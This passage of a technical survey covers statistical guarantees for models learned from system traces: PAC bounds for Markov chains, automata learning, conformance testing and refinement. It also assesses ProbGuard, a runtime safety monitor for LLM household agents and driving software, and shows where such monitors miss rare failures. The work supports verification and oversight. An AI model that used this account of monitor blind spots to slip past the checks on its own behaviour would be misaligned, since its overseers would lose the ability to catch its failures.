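*Measuring the Unmeasurable* shows the uncertainty by giving a 95% interval for every transition. In one framework, the probability of succeeding directly from the "retry" state is 0.034, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.092. The same method gives an interval from 0.02% to 3.4% for the state with 100 recorded moves and no failure, whose smoothed failure probability was 0.9%. The lower end is above zero only because of the added observation, so it is not evidence that the system can fail.

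### Stopping when the estimate is accurate enough

An analyst can also choose the accuracy first and record traces until the estimate is that accurate. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the estimate is within *ε* of the true probability unless the sample was unrepresentative, which has a probability of at most *δ*. Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, studied which properties of a learned chain can have such a guarantee. They assume that the real system is a Markov chain, that the analyst knows its states but not its transition probabilities, and that the analyst can reset the system to its starting state.

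They use an existing stopping rule for estimating a single probability. If a share *γ̂* of the *n* runs so far has the property, sampling can stop once

*n* ≥ (2/*ε*²) × ln(2/*δ*) × [¼ − (|½ − *γ̂*| − ⅔*ε*)²].

With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, this requires 182 runs if half of them have the property and 46 if none do. Hoeffding's simpler bound does not depend on the observed share, so it always requires ln(2/*δ*)/(2*ε*²) runs, which is 185 here.

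### The guarantee for time to failure

The first property is the probability that a system reaches a failure state before returning to the start. Engineers use this probability to calculate the mean time between failures. It applies to an agent's run if finishing a task counts as returning to the start.

For this property, frequency estimation is enough, because the failure probability computed from the learned chain exactly equals the share of recorded runs that failed. If 3 of 200 runs failed, that probability is 1.5%, however many states the chain has. The two are equal because each visit to an intermediate state has one move in and one move out, so the recorded visit counts solve the same equations as the chain's expected visit counts. The stopping rule for plain sampling therefore also applies to the chain.

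For this property, learning the chain thus takes as many runs as plain sampling. Thirty failure-free runs give an estimate of zero and an upper limit of 9.5%, with or without a chain. This partly answers the question Wang, Sun and colleagues raised in 2016 of whether learning is worth the effort when plain sampling is available.

The equality follows from arithmetic, so it holds even when the states are badly chosen. That is why merging the runs with and without database access left the overall risk at 1%. But the equality applies only to the starting state. Bazille and colleagues note that the chain's failure probability from a state in the middle of a run can differ from the failure rate among recorded runs that passed through that state.

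The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the system. With *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.001, about 38,000 runs were enough for a benchmark model with 1,719 trillion states. A chain learned this way is accurate for the chosen property, but the runs may visit most of its states rarely or never.

### Guarantees for many properties at once

Bazille and colleagues prove that no number of recorded traces can guarantee a learned chain that is accurate for every linear-time property, meaning every property of what happens along a single run. Unless the chain is exactly right, some property has a probability in the chain that differs from the true one by more than *ε*. An analyst therefore can't learn one chain and rely on it for any such property they later choose to check.

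For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and the learned value is 0.501. The probability of more than 5,005,000 heads in the first ten million tosses is below 0.1% for the real coin and above 99.9% under the learned value. If the learned value were closer to 0.5, a similar gap would appear over a longer series of tosses.

A guarantee is possible for all branching-time properties, which describe what can happen from each state, such as "the agent reaches a state from which a safe shutdown is impossible". Each property can be expressed as reaching one set of states while staying within another. A finite chain has only finitely many such sets, so, unlike in the coin example, no formula can magnify a small error without limit. The result excludes formulas that contain probability thresholds, because a tiny error can move a probability across a threshold and reverse the answer.

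This stronger guarantee also requires the analyst to know which transitions are possible, so that Laplace smoothing can keep them all in the chain. Bazille and colleagues choose *α* separately for each state, small enough that smoothing adds at most a tenth to the statistical error. For "working" in the three-state example, with 200 recorded moves and *ε* = 0.1, that makes *α* about 0.25 instead of 1. The traces must also visit every state often enough, and the number of visits needed depends on how strongly the chain magnifies errors.

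### The conditioning number

To measure this magnification, take a target state and all the other states from which the system can still reach it. Find the probability of leaving that group within *ℓ* steps, starting from the state where this is least likely. Bazille and colleagues call this probability the conditioning, Cond. If the errors in each state's transition probabilities add up to at most *η*, the error in the probability of reaching the target is less than

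*ℓ* × *η* / Cond.

The conditioning number *B* is the largest value of *ℓ*/Cond over all sets of target states, leaving out states that are certain to reach the target. It is large when the system can run for a long time before it is settled whether it will reach the target. In the three-state example, the agent leaves "working" with probability 0.1 at each step, so *B* is 10.

The number of visits each state needs grows with (1.1 × *B*)². With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the state "working" needs about 12,400 visits, or roughly 1,240 runs. Estimating only the probability of eventually becoming unsafe takes about 50 runs at the same accuracy.

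Bazille and colleagues give an example of why small errors in transition probabilities can matter so much. A system moves from its starting state to A with probability *τ*, moves to B with probability *τ*, and otherwise stays put. The learned chain shifts probability *η*/2 from A to B. The numbers below are for *τ* = 0.001 and *η* = 0.0018.

| Probability | Real system | Learned chain |
|---|---|---|
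| Stay, at each step | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Move to A, at each step | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Move to B, at each step | 0.001 | 0.0019 |
| Eventually reach A | 0.5 | 0.05 |

No transition probability is wrong by more than 0.0009, yet the probability of reaching A is a tenth of the true value. The system almost always stays put, so the probability of reaching A depends on the ratio of two very small numbers, and an error of 0.0009 is nearly as large as either of them. If A is the failure, an analyst who checks each transition probability to within 0.001 would accept a chain that gives a 5% risk when the true risk is 50%. The conditioning here is 2*τ* = 0.002, so the theorem's bound on the error is 0.0018/0.002 = 0.9, twice the actual error of 0.45.

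Using complete runs avoids this problem, but only for estimating where the system ends up. In this example, a run lasts 500 steps on average, and 185 runs would put the estimate within 0.1 of the true value of 0.5 with 95% confidence.

Bazille and colleagues measured how many observations (recorded steps) each guarantee required on five small systems with known probabilities, again with *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05.

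| System | States | Transitions | Observations for time to failure | Observations for all branching-time properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 191 | 1,463 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 991 | 4,159 |
| 3 | 30 | 900 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| 4 | 64 | 204 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
| 5 | 200 | 40,000 | 18,335 | 79,823 |

The stronger guarantee took three to eight times as many observations in four of the systems, and about 1,350 times as many in System 4. That system has nine components that can fail and be repaired, and all nine are very rarely down together. A guarantee for every property must cover properties that depend on what happens after all nine have failed, so the traces have to visit that state many times. In 1,000 repetitions on each of the first two systems, the time-to-failure estimate was within 0.1 of the true value 999 and 995 times, more than the 950 the guarantee required.

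### Intervals on every transition

An analyst can instead carry the uncertainty through to the final answer. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes the usual method for Markov decision processes. The analyst divides the allowed error probability *δ* equally among all the transitions, calculates an interval for each transition's probability, and then computes the lowest and highest probabilities of the property that are consistent with those intervals. An unseen but possible transition then has a range of probabilities instead of a zero or an invented value.

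The choice of interval makes a large difference for rare events. Suppose *δ* = 0.05 is split equally among a model's 100 transitions, so each gets 0.0005. If a transition to failure never occurred in 200 tries, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 14.4% on its probability. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the same reasoning as the zero-failure limit, gives 4.1%. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the exact interval always lies inside the Hoeffding one, so an analyst who uses Hoeffding's needs more runs to reach the same conclusion.

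### ProbGuard

ProbGuard, published at the software engineering conference ASE in October 2026, applies the bounds of Bazille and colleagues to a safety monitor. The expert's definition of the states took about 200 lines of code for household agents and 250 for driving. While the agent runs, the monitor uses the learned chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current state, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold *θ*.

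Some traffic rules have deadlines, so the monitor adds a countdown to the state. For example, once the light is green and nothing blocks the way, the car has 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, to start moving. If the countdown runs out first, the car enters a violation state, and the chain gives the probability of reaching it.

Wang and Wei calculated how many traces the guarantees would require at *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05. For household agents, *B* ranged from 1.0 to 481, and the guarantee for all branching-time properties required between 530 and 100,000 traces. For driving, *B* was between 10⁷ and 10⁸. The required number of visits includes a factor of *B*², which is at least 10¹⁴ for driving, so no test programme could supply enough visits.

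The driving figure is so high because the car stays in the same abstract state from one control cycle to the next more than 99.9% of the time, and some moves between states have a probability below 0.00001 per cycle. At ten cycles a second, the car would have to spend nearly three hours in a state, on average, to make such a move once. Wang and Wei therefore used frequency estimation for driving and relied on the time-to-failure guarantee, which required 185 to 1,016 traces.

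This choice again assigns zero probability to unseen transitions. It also leaves a gap in the guarantee, because the theorem covers the probability of failure from the starting state, while the monitor needs the probability from the run's current state. The smoothed version has a further gap because, as written, ProbGuard's learning algorithm checks the stopping rule only for states that have appeared in the traces. It can therefore stop before any trace has reached a particular unsafe state.

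The experiments used 30 traces per driving scenario or household task, fewer than any of these guarantees requires. The driving tests ran in the Apollo simulator, whose driving software combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. Wang and Wei also counted false alarms on safe traces from six scenarios.

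| Threshold *θ* | Warning time across the seven scenarios | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at the threshold where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe trace. At the threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, and the other four came 6 to 16 seconds before it. In six of the seven scenarios, ProbGuard at this threshold still warned earlier than REDriver, an existing monitor, did at its least strict setting. If the seven scenarios were independent trials, the zero-failure formula implies that detecting all seven violations would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 35%.

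The household agent, built on GPT-4o mini, performed tasks in a simulated home. ProbGuard either stopped it or added a warning to its prompt so that it could reconsider.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
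| Warn, *θ* = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe behaviour but also most useful work. Warning it at the same threshold reduced unsafe runs by about two thirds and kept four fifths of the completed tasks.

Wang and Wei argue that these results show the monitor is useful without certification. They deliberately used few traces to test whether it could give useful warnings with a realistic amount of data. They present the bounds as what a formal guarantee would require, and they do not claim one. Their argument is reasonable for a monitor, because an operator can measure its warnings and false alarms directly. The probabilities can be inaccurate as long as dangerous states score worse than safe ones.

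The argument does not extend to rare failures. The driving scenarios came from a tool that generates traffic violations, and the household agent was unsafe in two runs out of five without a monitor, so 30 traces could contain many examples of the failures the chain had to predict. If only 1 trace in 10,000 contained a failure, a sample of 30 would contain none 99.7% of the time.

More traces would not remove every problem either. Wang and Wei state that their guarantee covers estimation error but not errors from an inadequate abstraction. If the Markov assumption fails, the monitor's probabilities can be wrong even when the traces satisfy the stopping rule.

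### Why an error of 0.1 is too large for rare failures

An estimate within 0.1 of the true probability is informative when that probability is around 0.4, as it was for the household agent. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, an error of 0.1 is a thousand times the true probability. An estimate of zero with *ε* = 0.1 is compatible with any failure rate up to 10%, so for any system in that range an analyst could meet this accuracy by answering "zero" without recording anything.

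Bazille and colleagues remark that, for time to failure, an analyst who has never seen all nine components fail can still conclude that this is extremely improbable. The failure is extremely improbable in their system, but at *ε* = 0.1 the guarantee shows only that its probability is at most about 10%.

Dantas and colleagues propose safety requirements for agents, such as "the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01", and suggest extending ProbGuard's approach to check them. An estimate with *ε* = 0.1 could not show that an agent meets this requirement. By the exact formula, showing this would take 299 runs without a violation.

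For a limit of 1 in 10,000, *ε* has to be 0.0001 or smaller. Even with confidence fixed at 95%, the number of runs needed depends heavily on the method.

| Method for supporting "at most 1 in 10,000" | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Exact limit, no failures | 29,956 |
| Exact limit, one failure | about 47,400 |
| Stopping rule that uses the observed share, no failures | about 49,200 |
| Hoeffding's bound, which ignores the observed share | about 184 million |

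Measuring such a rate takes more runs than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate a true rate of 1 in 10,000 to within a tenth of its value, an analyst needs to see about 384 failures, which takes around 3.8 million ordinary runs. Sampling methods designed for rare events can reduce the number of runs by steering them towards the failure, if the analyst knows roughly how it happens.

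## Searching the real system for behaviour the model lacks

Recorded traces show only what the system did during recording. An analyst who can also choose the system's inputs and reset it to its starting state between runs can use active automata learning, in which a learning algorithm selects the inputs to try next. This method usually assumes that the system is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so the learned model is an automaton with an output for each input and no probabilities.

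### How L* builds an automaton

Most active methods descend from L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (Frohme, 2019) describes the two kinds of query L* requires. A membership query runs the system on a chosen sequence of inputs and returns the outputs. An equivalence query checks whether the hypothesis (the automaton built so far) behaves like the system on every possible sequence. If it doesn't, the query returns a sequence on which the two disagree.

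In one common version, the algorithm repeats four steps.

1. It runs short input sequences, and treats two of them as leading to the same state if every continuation tried so far gives the same outputs after both.
2. Once every input from every known state leads to a known state, it draws the hypothesis.
3. It makes an equivalence query and stops if the hypothesis is correct.
4. Otherwise it adds the endings of the disagreeing sequence to the continuations it tries, which splits at least one state, and goes back to step 1.

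Frohme's example is a coffee machine with four inputs: fill the tank with water, insert a pod, press the button, and clean. Once the water and pod are in place, pressing the button produces coffee, and the user must then clean the machine. Pressing the button too early permanently breaks the machine.

L* first compares histories using continuations of a single input. Filling the tank, inserting a pod or cleaning the machine at the start doesn't change the response to any next input, so L* groups these histories with the starting state. Pressing the button leads to a second state, in which nothing works. The first hypothesis therefore has two states, "working" and "broken", and never produces coffee. It agrees with the real machine on every sequence of one or two inputs.

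The sequence water, pod, button reveals the disagreement. When L* uses the endings of this sequence as extra continuations, it finds five states, but in this hypothesis a pod inserted before the water still has no effect. A second disagreement, on the sequence pod, water, button, leads L* to the correct automaton, which has six states.

Each disagreement adds at least one state to the hypothesis, which never has more states than the smallest automaton that describes the system. If such an automaton exists and the answers to the equivalence queries are perfect, L* must end with that automaton.

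No finite set of tests can establish that a black-box system matches the hypothesis. As Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, if the longest test has *N* inputs, a system can pass every test by behaving like the hypothesis for the first *N* inputs and differently afterwards. With a poor substitute for the equivalence query, L* could stop at the machine that never makes coffee. Analysts replace the query with random tests, systematic test suites or proofs about the system's code, and each supports a different claim.

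### Random tests

The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the system on an input sequence drawn from the test generator. The zero-failure calculation applies here too, with each disagreement counted as a failure. If about ln(1/*δ*)/*ε* independent tests produce no disagreement, the error is at most *ε* with confidence 1 − *δ*.

L* may make many equivalence queries, and random testing can wrongly accept the model on any of them. A standard remedy allows an error probability of *δ*/2 in the first round, *δ*/4 in the second and so on, for a total of at most *δ*. Round *i* then needs (ln(1/*δ*) + *i* ln 2)/*ε* tests. With *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, that is 369 tests in the first round and 993 in the tenth.

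The result is a PAC guarantee, and it can be entirely correct while the model lacks the one behaviour that matters. Suppose a controller accepts ten commands and produces an unsafe output only when six particular commands arrive one after another. There are 10⁶ sequences of six commands, and one of them is unsafe. The chance that 100,000 independent random sequences include it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 = 9.5%.

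So more than nine times out of ten, all the test results match a model that has a single state and no unsafe output. A model checker will correctly report that this model is safe. With 95% confidence, the tests show that the model's error is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/100,000), or about 0.00003. Its actual error is 0.000001, about a thirtieth of that bound. Finding the unsafe sequence with 95% probability would take about three million tests.

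The bound also applies only to the distribution that generated the tests. If the six commands form a routine that operators carry out in one session out of a hundred, the model is wrong in 1% of sessions, which is more than 300 times the bound.

Longer tests can help. A sequence of thirty random commands has 25 places where the six unsafe commands could begin, so 100,000 such tests have about a 92% chance of finding them, though they use five times as many commands as the same number of six-command tests. This works because the controller reacts to the six commands wherever they occur. If it reacted only to the first six commands after a reset, the extra length would not help.

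### Conformance testing and the extra states

Conformance testing replaces chance with a systematic suite. The best-known construction is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow published independently in the 1970s. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, write the suite as

*C* · Σ^(≤*k*+1) · *W*.

For each state of the hypothesis, *C* contains an input sequence that reaches it. Σ^(≤*k*+1) contains every sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs, and *W* contains sequences that distinguish any two states of the hypothesis. Each test joins one sequence from each set, in that order. If the system passes every test and has at most *k* more states than the hypothesis, the two behave identically on every input sequence. Unlike the PAC guarantee, this guarantee allows no error and does not depend on a test distribution.

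The number of tests grows exponentially with *k*. For the coffee machine, *C* has six sequences, and three endings are enough for *W*: pod then button, water then button, and clean. The number of longest tests is therefore 6 × 4^(*k*+1) × 3, which is 72 for *k* = 0, 1,152 for *k* = 2 and about 75 million for *k* = 10.

The controller with the unsafe sequence needs six states to track how many of the six commands have arrived, from none to five. The safe hypothesis has one state, so the analyst must choose *k* = 5 or more.

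| Equivalence test | Number of tests | Chance of finding the unsafe sequence | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, six commands each | 100,000 | 9.5% | Error of at most 0.00003 on such sequences, with 95% confidence |
| Random, thirty commands each | 100,000 | about 92% | The same bound for sequences of thirty |
| W-method, *k* = 4 | 100,000 | 0% | Exact agreement if the controller has at most five states |
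| W-method, *k* = 5 | 1,000,000 | 100% | Exact agreement if it has at most six states |

With *k* = 4, the suite contains every sequence of five commands, and the controller passes them all. However, the theorem does not apply, because the controller has one state too many.

Vaandrager and Melse doubt that testers of black boxes can justify a small *k*, because one extra yes-or-no variable can double a program's number of states. They propose assuming instead that every state of the system lies within *k* inputs of a state reached by one of the sequences in *C*. For a learned model with 55 states and 13 inputs, taken from a FreeBSD network server, this assumption with *k* = 2 covers systems with up to 9,309 states instead of 57. They prove that W-method suites already provide this stronger guarantee, while suites from three other well-known methods sometimes don't.

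This is a large improvement when there are many extra states but they are easy to reach. It does not help with the controller, because its last state is five commands from the start and *k* must still be 5. A failure that needs a long, exact sequence takes a lot of testing to find under either assumption.

Systematic test suites can still be worth running when nobody can justify the assumption behind their guarantee. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments in which researchers planted faults in an airbag controller and a speed monitor. W-method suites detected considerably more of these faults than random tests did, even among faults the guarantee didn't cover.

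### Checking the model against the code

If the analyst has the source code, a proof can replace tests. Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021) call their method in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking* grey-box because it learns from traces but uses the code to find behaviour the traces lack.

For each state of the learned automaton, the method generates a condition that whenever the system's variables match the label on a transition into that state, their next values must match the label on some transition out of it. A checker for C programs then tries to prove each condition. If a condition fails, the checker supplies an example of the missing step, which the method adds to the traces before learning a new automaton. If all the conditions hold, the automaton over-approximates the system's behaviour in the observed variables, so it can support a claim that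 some behaviour never occurs.

The checker starts each proof from arbitrary values of the variables, so it does not have to guess long input sequences. For the controller, one starting point would be a state where the program has already counted five correct commands and the unsafe output is one step away. Some starting values may be impossible in a real run, so the method uses a second proof to try to rule them out. If that proof is inconclusive, the method keeps the behaviour in the model, which therefore remains an over-approximation.

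Jeppu and colleagues applied the grey-box method to 28 control programs generated from Simulink, a tool that engineers use to design controllers. Most runs finished within an hour. They also tried to learn a model of each program from its traces on a million random inputs. Half of the models this produced still lacked some behaviour. For an automatic transmission controller, the model from random inputs had four states and met 20% of the conditions, while the grey-box method produced a complete model with five states in about an hour.

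Six of the state machines in the results exceeded the ten-hour limit. For two of these, the learned automaton already matched every transition of the original design, but the checker had not finished ruling out impossible cases, so an analyst would have a correct model without proof that it is complete.

The method works only on code that a checker can handle, which excludes large neural networks. An analyst could still apply it to the ordinary program around a network by treating the network's output as an arbitrary input.

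### Black-box checking

An analyst who cares about one safety requirement does not need a fully accurate model. Black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis introduced in 1999, therefore checks each hypothesis against the requirement before testing whether it is equivalent to the system. If the hypothesis violates the requirement, the analyst runs the offending inputs on the real system. Either the system also violates the requirement, or its response differs from the model's, in which case the learner has found a disagreement with a single run. The analyst runs the equivalence test, which takes much more work, only on a hypothesis that satisfies the requirement.

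Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, improved the equivalence test for physical control systems by measuring how close each run comes to violating a requirement. If the requirement is a speed below 120 and the car peaks at 113, the margin is 7. A genetic algorithm keeps the input sequences with the smallest margins and varies them. The search favours runs close to a violation because, when the hypothesis satisfies a requirement, any run of the system that violates it is also a disagreement between the two.

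The test system was a Simulink model of a car with an automatic transmission. At each of 30 steps, the throttle was either closed or fully open and the brake either off or fully on, which gives 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, input sequences. The table shows the number of requirements for which each method found a violation, averaged over ten attempts. Breach is an established tool that searches for violations without learning a model.

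| Requirements (number tested) | Pure random search | Black-box checking, random equivalence tests | Black-box checking, genetic search | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below a limit (9) | 5.7 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Speed is above a minimum in third gear (5) | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| No sharp slowdown after high speed (9) | 0.6 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| A new gear holds for a minimum time (12) | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |

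Black-box checking did much better than pure random search, even when its equivalence tests were random. This is probably because the model stores what each run revealed, so the checker can combine steps from separate runs into an untried sequence. The comparison with Breach is less direct because Breach had 15 minutes per requirement, while black-box checking had four hours per group of requirements, and Breach also searched intermediate throttle and brake positions.

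The learned models were specific to the requirements that guided the search. Waga took ten models learned for one group of requirements and checked them against four new ones. The checker reported 34 violations, five of which also occurred in the simulated car. For the same car, the models averaged 20 states for the gear requirements and 1,891 for a large group of speed requirements. The number of states depends on which outputs the analyst chooses to distinguish, which makes it even harder to justify a bound on the number of extra states.

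*Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) describes a method that reduces the number of equivalence tests. When the hypothesis satisfies the requirement, the method checks it against stricter versions of that requirement, such as the same condition over a longer period. The hypothesis is more likely to violate one of these, and running the violating inputs on the system may reveal a disagreement between the two. For one requirement, the average time to find a violation fell from 7.5 to 2.5 minutes.

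The hardest case was a requirement that the engine must not drop below a minimum speed within a second of running very fast. The system can violate this requirement, and a successful search took about 19,000 simulations on average with the new method and 27,000 with the old. But 5 of 50 attempts with the new method, and 13 of 50 with the old, reached the four-hour limit without finding a violation. As written, the algorithm returns "satisfied" when time runs out, so an analyst who ran it once would have had a 10% chance of getting this wrong result with the new method, or 26% with the old.

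### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries an internal state from each symbol to the next. It suits L* because it is deterministic, fast to run and easy to reset. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network to answer the membership queries. For the equivalence query, they divided the network's internal states into regions and compared the resulting finite model with the L* hypothesis. When the two disagreed on a sequence, they ran the network on it to see which was wrong, and refined that one.

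Some of the networks, including one that had learned to recognise simple email addresses, had classified every training and test string correctly, but the extraction still found short strings they misclassified. The test strings came from the same kind of generator as the training strings, while L* generated strings to distinguish one state from another, so it reached inputs that the generator rarely or never produced.

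In 2020 and 2021, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues applied black-box checking to such networks in their work on property-directed verification. Their method checks each hypothesis against the required property during learning, instead of extracting a complete automaton first.

### Language-model agents

Agents are much harder to query. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) argues that active learning fails for them because nobody can query an agent thousands of times while it operates live software, and it uses 2 to 10 recorded runs instead. The objection is weaker for an agent in a sandbox, but querying is still slow. If each run takes a minute, the 19,000 runs needed for the engine-speed requirement would take 13 days one after another.

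Randomness is a more basic obstacle. L* and the W-method treat one response to a sequence as the only possible response, but an agent may respond differently the next time. If it takes an unsafe action once in every 1,000 visits to a state, a single test that reaches that state will miss the action 99.9% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3,000 repetitions, and repeating each of the coffee machine's 1,152 tests that often would take about 3.5 million runs.

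In November 2026, Kocsis and colleagues began to extend the theory beyond deterministic systems by deriving complete test suites for nondeterministic automata, in which an input can lead to several states, and for automata whose transitions carry whole-number weights. Even with these results, testers still need to repeat a test when an agent's response depends on chance.

Current work on agents therefore learns mostly from recordings, as ATLAS does. *Automata from Agent Traces* rules out L* because L* makes queries that can't be answered from recorded logs. Its automata for twelve public datasets each have between 7 and 43 states, one for each type of activity plus a starting state. The method deletes any transition that occurred exactly once, unless it is the only way out of its state. This removes accidental detours, but it would also remove a failure that was logged only once.

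The same paper calculates how many traces are needed to see every transition. For a software-repair agent whose automaton has 51 transitions, 693 independent traces are enough with 95% confidence if each transition appears in at least 1% of traces. If the rarest appears in one trace in 10,000, the number rises to about 69,300.

An analyst with a sandbox can use such an automaton as a first hypothesis and then look for behaviour it lacks. The analyst can't dictate the agent's next action, but a test program can control what the tools return, for example by making a backup fail just before the agent deletes the original files. The analyst can then try combinations of errors, timeouts and permissions that never occurred together in the logs. Ten kinds of tool response over six steps again give a million combinations, and each may need many repetitions, so the analyst has to choose which to try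 first.

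## Checking a reported failure, and what a report of no failure leaves out

When a checker finds a failure in a learned model, it returns the steps or inputs that lead to the failure. The analyst can run them on the real system to see whether it fails too, as in black-box checking. When the checker finds no failure, the analyst has no such case to run.

| | The system can fail this way | The system cannot fail this way |
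|---|---|---|
| The model shows the failure | A replay confirms it | A replay exposes a spurious counterexample |
| The model shows no failure | Missed failure, nothing to replay | Correct result, nothing to replay |

The two cases in the bottom row look the same to the analyst, because the checker's output is identical in both.

### What a replay settles

If the real system fails in a replay, the failure is confirmed, however inaccurate the model was. A crude model can therefore be useful for finding failures even if its probabilities are unreliable.

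A replay that ends safely rules out the reported failure only if the system always responds in the same way. An agent that fails in 1% of replays has a 61% chance of getting through 50 of them without a failure. When the property sets a limit on a probability, the counterexample is a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. One run cannot confirm or refute it, so the analyst has to estimate how often the real system follows any of those paths.

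In their water-treatment paper, Wang and colleagues do this with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For a limit of 0.2, their experiments compare a rate of 0.25 with a rate of 0.15. A running ratio starts at 1. Each run that follows one of the counterexample's paths multiplies it by 0.25/0.15 = 1.67, and each run that doesn't multiplies it by 0.75/0.85 = 0.88. Sampling stops when the ratio reaches 19, which confirms the counterexample, or 1/19, which dismisses it. Six matching runs in a row are enough to confirm it, and 24 non-matching runs in a row are enough to dismiss it. Checking rare failures takes far more runs. For a limit of 0.001, a test that compares 0.0015 with 0.0005 needs about 2,900 non-matching runs in a row to dismiss a false alarm.

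### How refinement removes false alarms

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, uses false alarms to improve a model. It was designed for over-approximations. Suppose the model of the robot arm has a path from cell A through cell B to cell C, where a person stands. Replaying the path on the full description of the arm shows that the arm can reach only the left half of B from A, but can enter C only from the right half. The path is spurious, so the method splits B into two cells and checks the model again. It repeats this until it finds a real failure or no path to C remains.

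In that setting a clean result is trustworthy. The method has no step for missed failures because an over-approximation cannot have any.

Wang and colleagues adapted the loop to Markov chains learned from traces.

1. Describe each recorded situation by the yes-or-no questions that appear in the property.
2. Learn a chain and compute the probability of the unsafe event.
3. If the probability is within the limit, report the property as verified, hand over the chain and stop.
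4. Otherwise, find the smallest set of paths that exceeds the limit, and test it on the real system.
5. If the test confirms the counterexample, report a violation and stop.
6. If not, find a transition that is more probable in the chain than in the traces. Train a classifier to separate the recorded situations that made this transition from those that didn't, add its rule as a new question, and go back to step 2.

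One of their systems is a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it between users. The unsafe event is an attacker observing the true sender more than once. The classifier found a rule that separates the last round of the protocol from earlier ones. An attacker who has observed nothing before the last round can no longer observe the sender twice, but the first chain had merged these situations with ones where a second observation was still possible.

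The loop tests the system only in step 4, which it reaches only if the chain's risk is above the limit. In the three-state example, 20 clean runs give a chain with no move to "unsafe", so the loop would stop at step 3 on its first pass without testing the system. Step 6 has the same bias, since it looks for transitions whose learned probability is too high, not too low.

The experiments covered three protocols and hardware designs with known probabilities, and a simulator of the water treatment plant. The loop verified the property in every configuration, while two earlier learning methods failed on about half. But Wang and colleagues set each limit 20% above the true probability, so every property was true, and the experiments do not measure how often the loop verifies a false property. For a contract-signing protocol, the first chain already satisfied the limit, so the loop never compared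 it with the system.

Some of the final chains understated the risk. In one configuration of the water plant, a tank ran low with probability 0.3333 in long simulations but 0.2268 in the learned chain. If an analyst reused that chain to check a limit of 0.25, the check would pass even though the system exceeds the limit. A chain learned with the same questions from five times as many traces gave 0.2999, which would have shown that the system exceeds the limit.

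### Searches that end without a failure

The same loop works with surrogates. Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, present ARIsTEO, a tool for control systems whose simulations are slow. It runs the slow simulation once, fits a fast surrogate to the recorded inputs and outputs, and searches the surrogate for a violation. It then replays any violation it finds in the slow simulation. If the violation does not occur there, the tool adds the new recording to the training data and fits the surrogate again. The published algorithm has no step for when the search finds no violation in the surrogate.

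The evaluation of ARIsTEO compared it with S-Taliro, an established tool that searches the original model directly. Both tools ran 100 times at each of six budgets on five small control models. S-Taliro's budgets allowed more rounds, to make up for the time ARIsTEO spends on its surrogate.

| Control model | Runs in which ARIsTEO found a violation | Runs in which S-Taliro found one |
|---|---|---|
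| Automatic transmission | 85–100% | 4–13% |
| Engine fuel control | 100% | 73–95% |
| Blood glucose control | 13–40% | 4–21% |
| Room heating, version 1 | 0–11% | 2–8% |
| Room heating, version 2 | 4–13% | 2–10% |

Averaged over all models and budgets, ARIsTEO found a violation in 48% of runs and S-Taliro in 24%, so ARIsTEO succeeded twice as often. Menghi and colleagues describe this as 23.9% more violations, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. On an industrial satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate, ARIsTEO found a violation of every requirement in about four hours. S-Taliro, tried on the two strictest requirements, found no violations in the same time.

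The surrogate gave no advantage on the room-heating models. Menghi and colleagues point out that these have more outputs and shorter simulations, which makes an accurate surrogate harder to build. The results also give a rare measurement of how often a search misses a violation that exists. Some runs found violations in each room-heating model, but at the largest budget, 91% of ARIsTEO's runs on the first version and 93% on the second found none. If each run has a 9% chance of success, an analyst needs 32 independent runs for a 95% chance of finding a violation.

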